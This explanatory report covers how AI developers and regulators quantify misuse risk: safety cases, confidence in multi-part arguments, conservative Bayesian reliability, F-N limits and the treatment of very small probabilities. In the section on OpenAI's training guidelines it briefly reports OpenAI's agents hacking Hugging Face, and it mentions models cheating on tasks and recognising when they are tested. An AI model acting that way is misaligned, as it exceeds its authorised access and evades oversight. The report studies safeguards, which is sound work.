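Safeguards that work at release may not work a year later, so Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, the developer has to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

To find out how quickly a developer must act, Clymer and colleagues simulate a worst case in which the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether. The yearly rate of harm rises quickly, then levels off at a higher value. In their example, it still takes three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers need time to finish their attempts. Clymer and colleagues therefore consider a one-month deadline for the developer's response short enough, although they call the choice of one month arbitrary.

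This worst-case assumption is more useful than supposing that the safeguards never worked, which would make them worthless in every safety case. But it only helps with slow attacks. If an attacker could cause great harm within days, or with a handful of requests, the developer would probably be too late to stop it. Clymer and colleagues leave such attacks as an open problem.

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body whose researchers took part in the work, presents it as one approach among several. The alternatives include arguing that the model is unable to cause harm and protecting society from attacks, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. In the formula, such protection would lower the damage per success or the chance of success, whether or not attackers use the model.

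### How much confidence an argument can earn

Decision-makers will want to know how likely a safety case is to be right. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this for part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber argument. They distinguish confidence in an argument from any probability stated in the claim it supports. For example, a developer might be 95% confident in its argument that the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack is below 1%.

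Barrett and colleagues expanded the part of the safety case about novel attacks, using hypothetical details. One branch is the claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Another is that an AI-enabled attack would do less than $1 billion of damage in that time, because no past novel attack has done more in the seven days after its detection. They include possible objections, such as staff failing to follow the emergency procedure under pressure, and don't present the argument as strong. The historical claim looks fragile, since Halstead and Righetti put the damage from the WannaCry worm at about $1 billion.

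Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely the lowest-level claims were to be true by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing what others think. They used only language models as experts, and argue that this makes the procedure reproducible and potentially more transparent than asking people. But the procedure could also reproduce the same error every time, and SaferAI's simulated experts gave much lower estimates than its human experts for several factors.

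Barrett and colleagues then calculated that to be 95% confident in a small, seven-component fragment of the safety case, they would need to be 99.3% confident in each component. They think this would be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about future events, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

The required confidence is so high because all the claims have to be true. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

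| Claims that must all be true | Overall confidence if each is 95% | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 7 | 70% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 99.9% |

The 60% figure assumes that the claims are independent. Barrett and colleagues also use a more pessimistic method, which adds up the doubt about each claim. Ten claims with 5% doubt each add up to 50%, so the overall confidence is at least 50% however the claims are related. If all ten were true or false together, it would be 95%. A developer that wants to report more than 50% has to explain how the claims are related.

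A model could be harmless even if one of the claims in its safety case is false, so being 60% confident that all the claims are true doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that the model is dangerous. If a claim is false, the developer has failed to show that the model is harmless, and under a strict burden of proof that would be enough to stop the release.

A developer can gain confidence in a conclusion by offering separate arguments for it. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, there is an 84% chance that at least one is. Two arguments would help much less if one relied on low test scores and the other on the opinions of experts who had read those scores, because one bad test could undermine both. The developer can also make a weaker claim that is easier to prove, such as that the chance of severe harm is below a certain limit, rather than that there is no risk.

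Many safety practitioners distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 19 of them. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods for assessing confidence, and only one had a positive view. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the approach Barrett and colleagues used, say the absolute figures mean little and should be used only to compare arguments or find the weakest steps. The figures also leave out the chance that the whole argument is misconceived.

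### Borrowing from reliability engineering

Software engineers face a narrower version of the same problem when a system has passed many tests and they want to know how likely it is to fail in use. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it on the test results. But engineers seldom know enough to justify a complete prior.

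Assessors who use conservative Bayesian inference state only the beliefs they can defend. They then consider every prior that fits those beliefs, update each one on the test results, and report the most pessimistic estimate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the prior that produces this estimate as the most conservative one consistent with what the assessor knows. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the estimate gets closer to the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor can specify more of the prior.

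Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and will commit themselves to nothing else. They want to show that it fails at most once in 100. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 100, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. After *n* independent tests without a failure, their confidence is at least

*0.9 × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)*

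This gives 90% before any tests, 96% after 100 and 99.3% after 300. The engineers needed the initial belief but didn't have to invent the rest of the distribution. Without that belief, the worst prior would be certainty that the system is unacceptable, which no number of successful tests could change.

The tests may also share something, such as easy conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, in that case, a longer run of successes can make a cautious assessor less confident when the other evidence is weak. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system fails once in 1,000 uses on average, independently each time, and a 10% chance that it fails 10% of the time but the tests are so alike that they all succeed or all fail together. The reliable system would pass 5,000 tests in a row only 0.7% of the time, while the worse one would do so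 90% of the time. After 5,000 successes, the chance that the system is the reliable one therefore drops from 90% to 6%, because such a long run is more likely to come from tests that are too similar to reveal much than from a reliable system.

This method is hard to apply to human attackers. It assumes that the system will face much the same demands in use as in the tests, but attackers look for demands the tests left out. They can also learn from one another, so one person's success may make the next person's more likely.

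Even if attackers behaved just like the testers, there might be far more of them. Suppose 300 testers fail to get past a model's safeguards, and the developer started with the same 90% belief as the engineers. The developer could then be 99.3% confident that a similar person has at most a 1% chance of succeeding. But if 10,000 people tried and each had only a 0.1% chance, ten would succeed on average, and at least one almost certainly would.

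The method is better suited to parts of a safety case where nobody is trying to cause a failure. For example, a developer that could run enough varied tests could use it to assess how reliably an automated system cuts off access to a model. Stating a few defensible beliefs and looking for the worst case that fits them could also help with estimates about attackers, but if those beliefs don't limit the number of attackers, the worst case will be very bad.

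### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Developers have so far used most of these arguments to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI has started to apply the idea to training as well, after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. On September 29 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the steps asked of developers. They should check training data and penalise models that cheat on their tasks. They should also repeatedly attack their own isolated test environments to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and use live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as they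 are for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

The Indian Express's report on the guidelines gives no numerical target for acceptable risk. It says developers should set "blocking thresholds" for models that recognise when they are being tested, but gives no figures for these. The guidelines exclude deployment and are mainly about models that act against their developer's wishes, so a developer could follow them all and still have no argument that misuse risk is low. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would be a huge improvement on current practice.

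By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release to customers.

Later that month, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company argued that common standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind their rivals. The first proposed threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI also suggested basing common benchmarks on perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity would give developers a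 number to compare, but it measures a model's ability, so they would still need estimates of attackers and damage to turn it into a limit on harm.

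## The case for weighting severe harms more than proportionally

Anyone who sets a limit on harm has to decide how to compare harms of different sizes. Measured by expected harm, one attack that kills a million people is as bad as 10,000 attacks that kill 100 each. Many people feel that the single attack is worse and that developers should take special care to prevent it. They may be asking for any of four things.

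### Four proposals

Suppose an analyst puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack at 1%, so its expected harm is $1 billion a year.

| Proposal | What the analyst or developer does |
|---|---|
| Raise the stated probability | Reports 2% instead of 1% |
| Give the harm extra weight | Reports 1%, but counts the damage as $200 billion |
| Demand stronger evidence before dismissing it | Requires better test results before treating the chance as negligible |
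| Test for it more | Spends more of the testing budget on it |

Doubling the probability and doubling the weight both bring the total to $2 billion a year. But doubling the probability also misleads anyone who only wants to know how likely the attack is. An emergency planner would prepare for one attack every 50 years instead of one every 100. A weight stays visible, so people who disagree with it can remove it.

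Demanding stronger evidence doesn't change the estimate itself. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety claims should require stronger evidence the more severe and harder to reverse the possible failure is. He borrows the idea from industries such as aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. He doesn't want AI developers to adopt that number, because they have no comparable accident record to calculate it from.

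A supporter of plain expected harm can agree with him. In the earlier example, a $50 million safeguard against $10 billion of damage was worth having if the chance of that damage exceeded 0.5%. Against $100 billion of damage, the same safeguard is worth having if the chance exceeds 0.05%. The probability of the graver harm must therefore be ten times lower before the safeguard stops being worthwhile, even when harms are weighted only in proportion to their size.

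An aviation fuel depot in Hong Kong lost its permit because its safety assessors dismissed a grave scenario too quickly. *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020) describes the case. The assessors identified the sudden loss of all the fuel in a tank as a hazard, but judged it so unlikely that they did not calculate the risk. The owner of a nearby steel mill argued that the official brief required a calculation for every scenario that could kill people. Two courts rejected the challenge, but the Court of Final Appeal upheld it in 2006 and quashed the permit.

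More testing doesn't always make sense for the gravest harms, though it seems the least controversial of the four proposals. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, a $50 million safeguard would prevent all the damage, and a test gives no false alarms but misses a dangerous model 5% of the time. If the model passes, its chance of being dangerous falls to about 0.05%. If a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in damage, the remaining expected harm is about $5 million, and the developer can drop the safeguard. If it would cause $1 trillion in damage, the remaining expected harm is about $500 million, and the developer should keep the safeguard whatever the result. The test can't change that second decision unless its miss rate falls to about 0.5%.

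### Limits on frequency and severity

Regulators of chemical plants and tunnels have argued about extra weight for decades, and some have written it into their limits. They plot the number of deaths, *N*, against *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. A plant is within the limit if its curve stays below a line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, gives the general formula for the line as

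*F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α*

where *C* sets the height of the line and *α* its steepness. If both axes are logarithmic, the line is straight and has a slope of −*α*.

The slope's effect is small near the starting point and grows very large further away. Suppose a regulator allows accidents with 100 or more deaths once in 10,000 years.

| Deaths | Limit with a slope of −1 | Limit with a slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
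| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills exactly a million people is allowed to contribute 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as one that kills exactly 100. With a slope of −2, it is allowed to contribute only 0.000001. A regulator who applied the steeper line to accidents this large would treat each death in the larger accident as 10,000 times as bad as a death in the smaller one.

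### Which regulators use which slope

The ship-classification company DNV GL compared these limits in 2015 for the European Maritime Safety Agency. The last column of the table shows the result of each formula for an accident with 100 deaths.

| Place and activity | Highest tolerable frequency per year | At 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, industrial plants | 0.001 ÷ N² | 1 in 10 million |
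| Flanders, industrial plants | 0.01 ÷ N² | 1 in 1 million |
| Denmark, road tunnels | 0.4 ÷ N² | 1 in 25,000 |
| Hong Kong, hazardous installations | 0.001 ÷ N | 1 in 100,000 |
| Italy and the Czech Republic, road tunnels | 0.1 ÷ N | 1 in 1,000 |

The limits at 100 deaths differ by a factor of 10,000, so the regulators disagree about much more than the slope. Several of the lines also stop at 1,000 deaths, so extending them to a million, as in the earlier table, goes a thousand times beyond the range they were written for.

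The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* gives two reasons for a slope steeper than −1. A large accident can overwhelm the emergency services, so that more of the victims die, and it can hit one neighbourhood or workforce harder than that community can bear. But the agency admits that nobody can quantify these effects and that no specific argument supports a slope of −2. It suggests that the slope could be −1 up to about five deaths, which ordinary emergency services can cope with, and steeper than −2 above 500 to 1,000 deaths. It thought such changes would rarely matter in Denmark, because plants that break the limit usually do so in the middle of their curves, whereas most of the argument about AI misuse concerns the far end, where death tolls are highest.

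A slope of −2 can be derived, but the derivation starts from another choice. TU Delft describes a rule from a Dutch committee on flood defences, which limits the average number of deaths a year plus three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies from year to year. If an accident has a small yearly chance *p* of killing *N* people at once, the standard deviation is about *N*√*p*. For rare accidents this is much larger than the average, so the rule in effect limits *N*√*p*, and therefore its square, *pN*², which gives a slope of −2. The committee could have penalised variation in some other way, and the multiplier of three was also a judgement.

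Hong Kong appears to have chosen the gentler slope of −1, but only up to 1,000 deaths. At that point, the limit in its Planning Department's guidelines drops vertically from 1 in a million a year to 1 in a billion. Hung and Lee, who work for the territory's environment department, explain that the government wanted to keep dangerous plants away from crowded districts in one of the world's most densely populated cities. A regulator can therefore use a slope of −1 and still be extremely averse to large disasters.

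O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use*, reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive looked for evidence that the public wants extra weight on large accidents and found little. People did react more strongly to accidents that they dreaded, that seemed to warn of further accidents, or that they could blame on a company or the government. The balance of opinion was that regulators might consider the scale of an accident in their decisions, but should keep any aversion to large accidents out of the numerical estimate. O'Donnell's sample lines include no explicit aversion. His reference point is an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years. A line with a slope of −1 through that point also passes through 100 deaths once in 10,000 years, which is where the earlier table starts.

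DNV GL cites similar surveys, in which the public did not want more weight on rare accidents with many deaths when researchers asked directly and removed differences in blame and control. An AI-assisted attack would probably provoke strong dread, blame and fear of further attacks, so people may well want more effort to prevent one. But the same would be true of an attack that killed 20 people, so this preference doesn't support giving each death more weight as the number of deaths rises.

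Nuclear regulators often use separate limits instead of a line. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that American reactor operators must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The limit for a release is 100 times stricter, which is less than proportional if a large release would do 1,000 times as much harm as core damage that stays inside the plant.

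### Is a slope of −1 neutral?

TU Delft calls a slope of −1 "risk neutral". This is right for a plant with only one possible accident because, as Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines*, frequency times deaths is the same everywhere on such a line.

The claim fails when accidents can vary in size, as they can at real plants. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with a limit of 1 ÷ *N*. One system has an accident every ten years on average that kills 10 people, and another has one every hundred years that kills 100. Each causes one expected death a year and just meets the limit. If a regulator assesses the two together and doubles the limit to 2 ÷ *N*, the combined system ought to just meet it too. But the frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is now 0.11 a year, against a limit of 0.2, so the combined system reaches only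 55% of the limit even though neither system has changed.

The reason is that the result depends only on the point where a system's curve comes closest to the limit, or goes furthest beyond it, so the system can have a lot of risk at every other size without affecting the result. Under the line of 0.01 ÷ *N* from the earlier example, a plant whose only accident kills exactly 100 people can have 0.01 expected deaths a year. A plant that touches the line at every size from one death to a million can have 0.14, about 14 times as many, and a regulator would call both just tolerable. Every further factor of ten in the size of the largest accident would allow another 0.023 expected deaths a year.

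Someone who wants neutrality should therefore limit the expected number of deaths directly. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) recommends minimising "expected disutility", meaning the average harm, instead of comparing curves with lines. An analyst who thinks a death in a large disaster is worse than one in a small disaster can include a specific extra weight in the measure of harm before taking the average. This makes the judgement explicit, and systems that are tolerable separately are also tolerable together.

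Steeper lines don't quite express risk aversion in the usual sense either. In decision theory, risk-averse people always prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. *Risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, a study for the US Department of Energy, argues that a line steeper than −1 expresses a weaker attitude. It also argues that a curve with a varying slope would express that attitude equally well as long as it stayed steeper than −1, so a slope of −2 has no special status.

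DNV GL saw regulators moving away from such lines, or using them only as guides to where extra safety might be worth the money. When the Dutch authorities applied their limit for industrial plants to Schiphol airport, the airport far exceeded it. DNV GL concludes that the limit was wrong for airports, which bring society different benefits, rather than that the airport was intolerable. The same objection would apply to holding an AI model to a chemical plant's limit.

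### The average of the worst cases

Banks and insurers often emphasize severe losses in another way, by using conditional value at risk. An analyst picks a share of outcomes, such as the worst 1% of years, and reports the average loss in those years. If the share is 100%, the result is ordinary expected harm. As the share shrinks, the result approaches the largest possible loss.

The measure distinguishes between the two risks described at the beginning of the report, which had the same average yearly loss. The first was 20 attempted attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of doing $5 billion of damage. The second was a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion.

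| | 20 attempts a year | Trillion-dollar event |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all years | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 99th percentile | $10 billion | $0 |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | $10.5 billion | $100 billion |
| Average of the worst 0.1% of years | $15 billion | $1 trillion |

The second row shows why someone worried about catastrophe shouldn't rely on a percentile. The trillion-dollar event happens in only one year in a thousand, so the average of the worst 1% of years includes it but the 99th percentile misses it. An analyst who reported only the percentile would rank the event as the safer risk.

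Conditional value at risk also avoids a weakness of weighting deaths directly. O'Donnell warns that extra weights can lead to inconsistent decisions through "salami slicing". If a planner squares the number of deaths, a housing estate where one accident could kill 100 people scores 10,000, but ten applications for a tenth of the estate score 100 each, or 1,000 in total. A builder could reduce the score by 90% without changing the danger. With conditional value at risk, the scores of the parts always add up to at least the score of the whole.

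The analyst still has to choose what share of the worst years to average, and the choice matters. In the table, the trillion-dollar event looks about ten times worse than the frequent attacks if the share is 1%, and about 65 times worse if it is 0.1%. The measure also puts all the emphasis on the tail without adding any information about it. If the event's annual probability is 0.01% rather than the analyst's guess of 0.1%, the average of the worst 1% of years falls from $100 billion to $10 billion.

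### Arguments for extra weight

The simplest argument is that people can't recover from some losses. After a small attack, defenders can find the weakness and fix it before the next one. Suppose an analyst expects ten attacks that kill 1,000 people each, but defenders would stop the method after the third, so the toll would be 3,000 instead of 10,000. A single attack that kills 10,000 people gives defenders no such chance. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but extra weight would be a substitute for a correction that a careful analyst could make directly, by lowering the expected toll of the small attacks.

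The same is partly true of the argument that a large disaster can destroy the institutions people need for recovery. Suppose that 20% of victims die when 1,000 people are poisoned, but 60% die when 100,000 are poisoned, because the hospitals are full. The larger poisoning has 100 times as many victims and 300 times as many deaths. An analyst should include those deaths in the damage estimate. An estimate based on past epidemics, such as Righetti's, already includes some of the effect of overwhelmed hospitals, and adding a weight for it would count that part twice.

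A death toll leaves out some consequences. If a government stops functioning or trade breaks down for years, survivors suffer too, and later generations may be poorer. A disaster that killed everyone would also prevent every life that might have followed. These losses may well grow faster than the number of deaths. When nobody can estimate them, giving extra weight to deaths in larger disasters is a crude way to avoid counting the losses as zero. This seems to be the best argument for extra weight, but it applies only until someone can estimate these losses better.

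Other supporters appeal to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probability itself. Suppose every expert puts the chance of one attack at 1%, but for a second attack, half say 0.1% and half say 1.9%. The average is 1% for both, but many people would pay more to prevent the second because they dislike not knowing the odds. Severe harms are usually rarer, so their probabilities are usually vaguer, and people who dislike ambiguity will tend to give them more weight.

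But a dislike of ambiguity supports giving severe harms extra weight only because their odds tend to be vague. It would also support extra weight for a small harm with unknown odds, but not for a large one with well-known odds. The downsides of caution can be vague too. A developer that withholds a model may delay medical research by an amount nobody can estimate, and a person who dislikes ambiguity should also dislike that.

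Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli note that a simple count of expected lives saved ignores both how fairly a risk is shared and how society feels about the number of people who might die. These concerns can conflict. If a village of 1,000 people had to choose between the certain death of one villager, picked at random, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies, each villager would face a 1 in 1,000 risk either way, and the expected number of deaths would be one. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophe will choose the single death, but someone who thinks it unfair for one person to bear the whole loss might choose the gamble.

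### Arguments against extra weight

The main moral objection to extra weight is that every death matters equally. A person who dies in an attack on one hospital loses as much as a person who dies in a pandemic, and so does that person's family. Expected harm already takes severity into account, because an attack that kills a million people counts 10,000 times as much as one that kills 100. Supporters of giving it even more weight have to say what the additional harm is and who suffers it.

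Giving extra weight to severe harms also means accepting more expected deaths overall. With a slope of −2, each death in a million-death attack counts as much as 10,000 deaths in attacks that kill 100. A government that followed this rule would prevent 0.001 expected deaths from the million-death attack rather than nine from the smaller attacks, a choice few people would defend. A slope of −1.2 would lower the ratio to about 6 to 1, which sounds more reasonable. But no regulator in DNV GL's comparison uses that slope, and there is no evidence for it either.

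DNV GL gives an example from shipping. A large passenger ship can have a deadlier accident than a small one, so the large ship has more difficulty meeting a fixed limit on large accidents. If shipping companies responded by replacing one large ship with several small ones, total deaths might rise. DNV GL cites theoretical work by Evans and Verlander which found that such limits tend to lead to more deaths than a plain comparison of costs and benefits.

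A developer could make the same mistake with AI misuse. Fraud and ransomware do their damage through many separate crimes, none close to catastrophic. If safety staff work only on catastrophic risks, they may neglect a large, fairly certain harm to slightly reduce a very uncertain one. Sometimes the extra weight is unnecessary because unweighted estimates already justify that choice. Righetti's best estimate for bioterrorism, for example, runs to thousands of deaths a year.

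### One number when errors have unequal costs

Another reason to use a higher figure for severe harms is that underestimating them may do more damage than overestimating them. This argument doesn't depend on thinking that a death in a catastrophe is worse than any other death.

Suppose an analyst has a full probability distribution for some quantity but can report only one number. If the number is too low, each unit of error costs *c_under*, and if it is too high, each unit costs *c_over*. Now let the analyst raise the number by one small unit. If the truth is above the number, this saves *c_under*. If the truth is below it, this wastes *c_over*. The analyst should keep going until the two balance:

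*c_under × (chance the truth is higher) = c_over × (chance the truth is lower)*

The two chances add up to one, so at the best number

*chance the truth is lower = c_under ÷ (c_under + c_over)*

If each unit of underestimation does as much harm as each unit of overestimation, the analyst should report the median. If it does 19 times as much harm, the analyst should report the 95th percentile, because 19 ÷ (19 + 1) is 95%.

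The table applies the rule to the two lognormal examples from the first section. Both have a median of $100 million a year, but one has a 90% interval from $10 million to $1 billion and the other from $1 million to $10 billion.

| Cost of an underestimate compared with an overestimate | Percentile to report | Narrower interval | Wider interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th | $100 million | $100 million |
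| 3 to 1 | 75th | $260 million | $660 million |
| 9 to 1 | 90th | $600 million | $3.6 billion |
| 19 to 1 | 95th | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 99 to 1 | 99th | $2.6 billion | $67 billion |

The reported figure rises much faster when the analyst knows less. For Righetti's baseline, treating underestimates as 19 times as bad as overestimates would raise it from 2,000 deaths a year to 35,000. Reporting the mean also looks less cautious than it did, or at least less unusual. In the narrower example, the mean of $270 million is close to the 75th percentile, which is about what an analyst would report if they thought underestimates were three times as bad as overestimates.

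Graver harm can justify reporting a higher percentile because it makes underestimates more costly. Suppose a developer buys protection in proportion to the reported yearly probability of an attack. Each percentage point of overestimation wastes $10 million on protection, while each point of underestimation adds 1% of the attack's damage to the public's expected losses. If the attack would do $1 billion of damage, both errors cost $10 million per point, and the analyst should report the median. If it would do $19 billion, underestimating costs 19 times as much as overestimating, and the analyst should report the 95th percentile, rising to the 99th if the damage would be $99 billion.

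This works only under some conditions. If the analyst reports expected damage in dollars rather than a probability, the number already includes severity, and a dollar of error may matter equally for large and small attacks. Overestimates may also cause larger losses when the suspected harm is graver. A developer might respond to a suspected pandemic risk by withholding a model, which could cost billions, and the ratio of losses from underestimating to losses from overestimating could then be lower for the graver harm. The rule also assumes that doubling an error doubles the resulting loss. For irreversible harm, the loss from an underestimate may grow faster than that, and the 95th percentile might not be high enough.

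An analyst who follows the rule in effect raises the stated figure. As described earlier, readers may then mistake the figure for the analyst's belief, taking 3% as the estimated chance when it is the safest number to give them. The analyst can avoid this confusion by stating the percentile and the cost ratio behind the figure.

If the analyst can report the full distribution, most of the reason for choosing one cautious number disappears. A developer that thinks underestimates are three times as bad as overestimates can read off the 75th percentile, and a regulator that thinks they are 19 times as bad can read off the 95th. Neither could do this from a report that gave only "$1 billion". The analyst also seldom knows how much an error will harm the people who use the estimate. The case for a single high figure is strongest when the analyst does know this, and when the user must enter one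 number into a rule and will not look at anything else.

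## The case against relying on very small probabilities

An analyst who reports the full distribution still assumes that the model behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this assumption matters most when the estimated probability of disaster is very small. They wrote about dangers such as asteroids and particle accelerators, but their argument applies to any claim that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

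### The chance that the argument is wrong

If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

*P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)*

Ord and colleagues give an example in which a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The evidence therefore supports a probability of about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, because the risk if the argument is sound adds almost nothing. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

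One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report contains a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals, and many other papers have flaws that don't warrant retraction. In hospitals, where an arithmetic mistake can kill, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error.

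The correction matters much less for larger probabilities. The table uses invented figures: a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is.

| Probability in the report | Overall probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 101 times higher |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 917 | 9% higher |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | None |

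Righetti's estimates for an engineered epidemic, 0.15% a year and 1% with AI help, belong in the lower half of the table. Doubts about his model could lower these estimates as well as raise them, since he may have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this, and say that doubt reliably raises an estimate only when the estimate is extremely low to begin with.

Their argument is a bigger problem for a developer that claims its model adds almost no risk. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of a severe attack at 1 in a million, and the developer is 95% confident that the safety case is sound. That much confidence is hard to achieve when a safety case has many parts. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 when the safety case is unsound, the overall yearly chance is about 1 in 20,000.

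The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is hard to estimate. The estimate has to come from outside the argument, such as from history or a cruder calculation, and Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have very little idea of it. They instead work out how low the chance would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. For the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, they suppose a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had given a good reason to believe it was that low.

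### Errors that pessimistic inputs don't fix

Using the most pessimistic inputs that fit the data does not protect against a model that leaves something out. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy.

SaferAI's nine cyber models have a similar gap because none covers a self-spreading worm. An analyst could set every input at its 95th percentile and still count the damage from worms as zero. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another possible gap, in which attackers combine several AI models that testers have found to be safe individually.

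Finding a flaw in a risk estimate doesn't always mean the danger was greater than estimated. A safety report for an accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the chance that it would produce a planet-destroying particle below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two researchers found a serious flaw. The report had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion.

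Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, appointing a team to argue that the danger is real, and looking for independent arguments that reach the same result. They also suggest checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller, more frequent disasters. An analyst can do this with ransomware attacks, but there have been hardly any small engineered epidemics to check against.

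A common objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related worry called Pascal's mugging, in which someone justifies any demand by claiming that a large enough disaster is at stake. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Most of the misuse estimates so far, which run from about 0.1% to 1.5% a year, are also far from tiny.

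### More caution, or no probabilities?

People who share these doubts about risk estimates can reach opposite conclusions. Collman, Rogero and Brewer want far more caution. Their essay, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviews the safety frameworks of five AI companies, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the essay as the authors' own view.

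Collman and colleagues complain that the companies list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and treat the rest as negligible. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that it had not left out any threat that carried substantial risk, but in the same document it left out highly persuasive AI models because it did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that Anthropic could reasonably leave persuasion out only if it could show that the risk was below some stated figure.

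They want developers to publish an estimate of the total risk, including dangers nobody has thought of, even if part of it is a guess. A statement like "we estimate a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated" would count. In effect, they are asking for the second half of Ord and colleagues' formula. They also want developers to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits.

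OpenAI now treats test results as a lower bound, as they wanted, but neither it nor Anthropic gave probabilities for the decisions described earlier.

The formula supports the request for numbers better than it supports a halt. Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligent AI, so a failed safety argument looks extremely dangerous to them. Someone concerned only with misuse needs a different estimate of the risk if the argument fails. Suppose a developer's argument that its model can't help bioterrorists has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the model adds as much risk as the AI in Righetti's main scenario, 0.85 percentage points a year. The chance of error alone then adds 0.085 percentage points a year. At Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 2,100 expected deaths a year, enough to justify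 very expensive safeguards. Whether it justifies withholding the model depends on what the public would lose without it.

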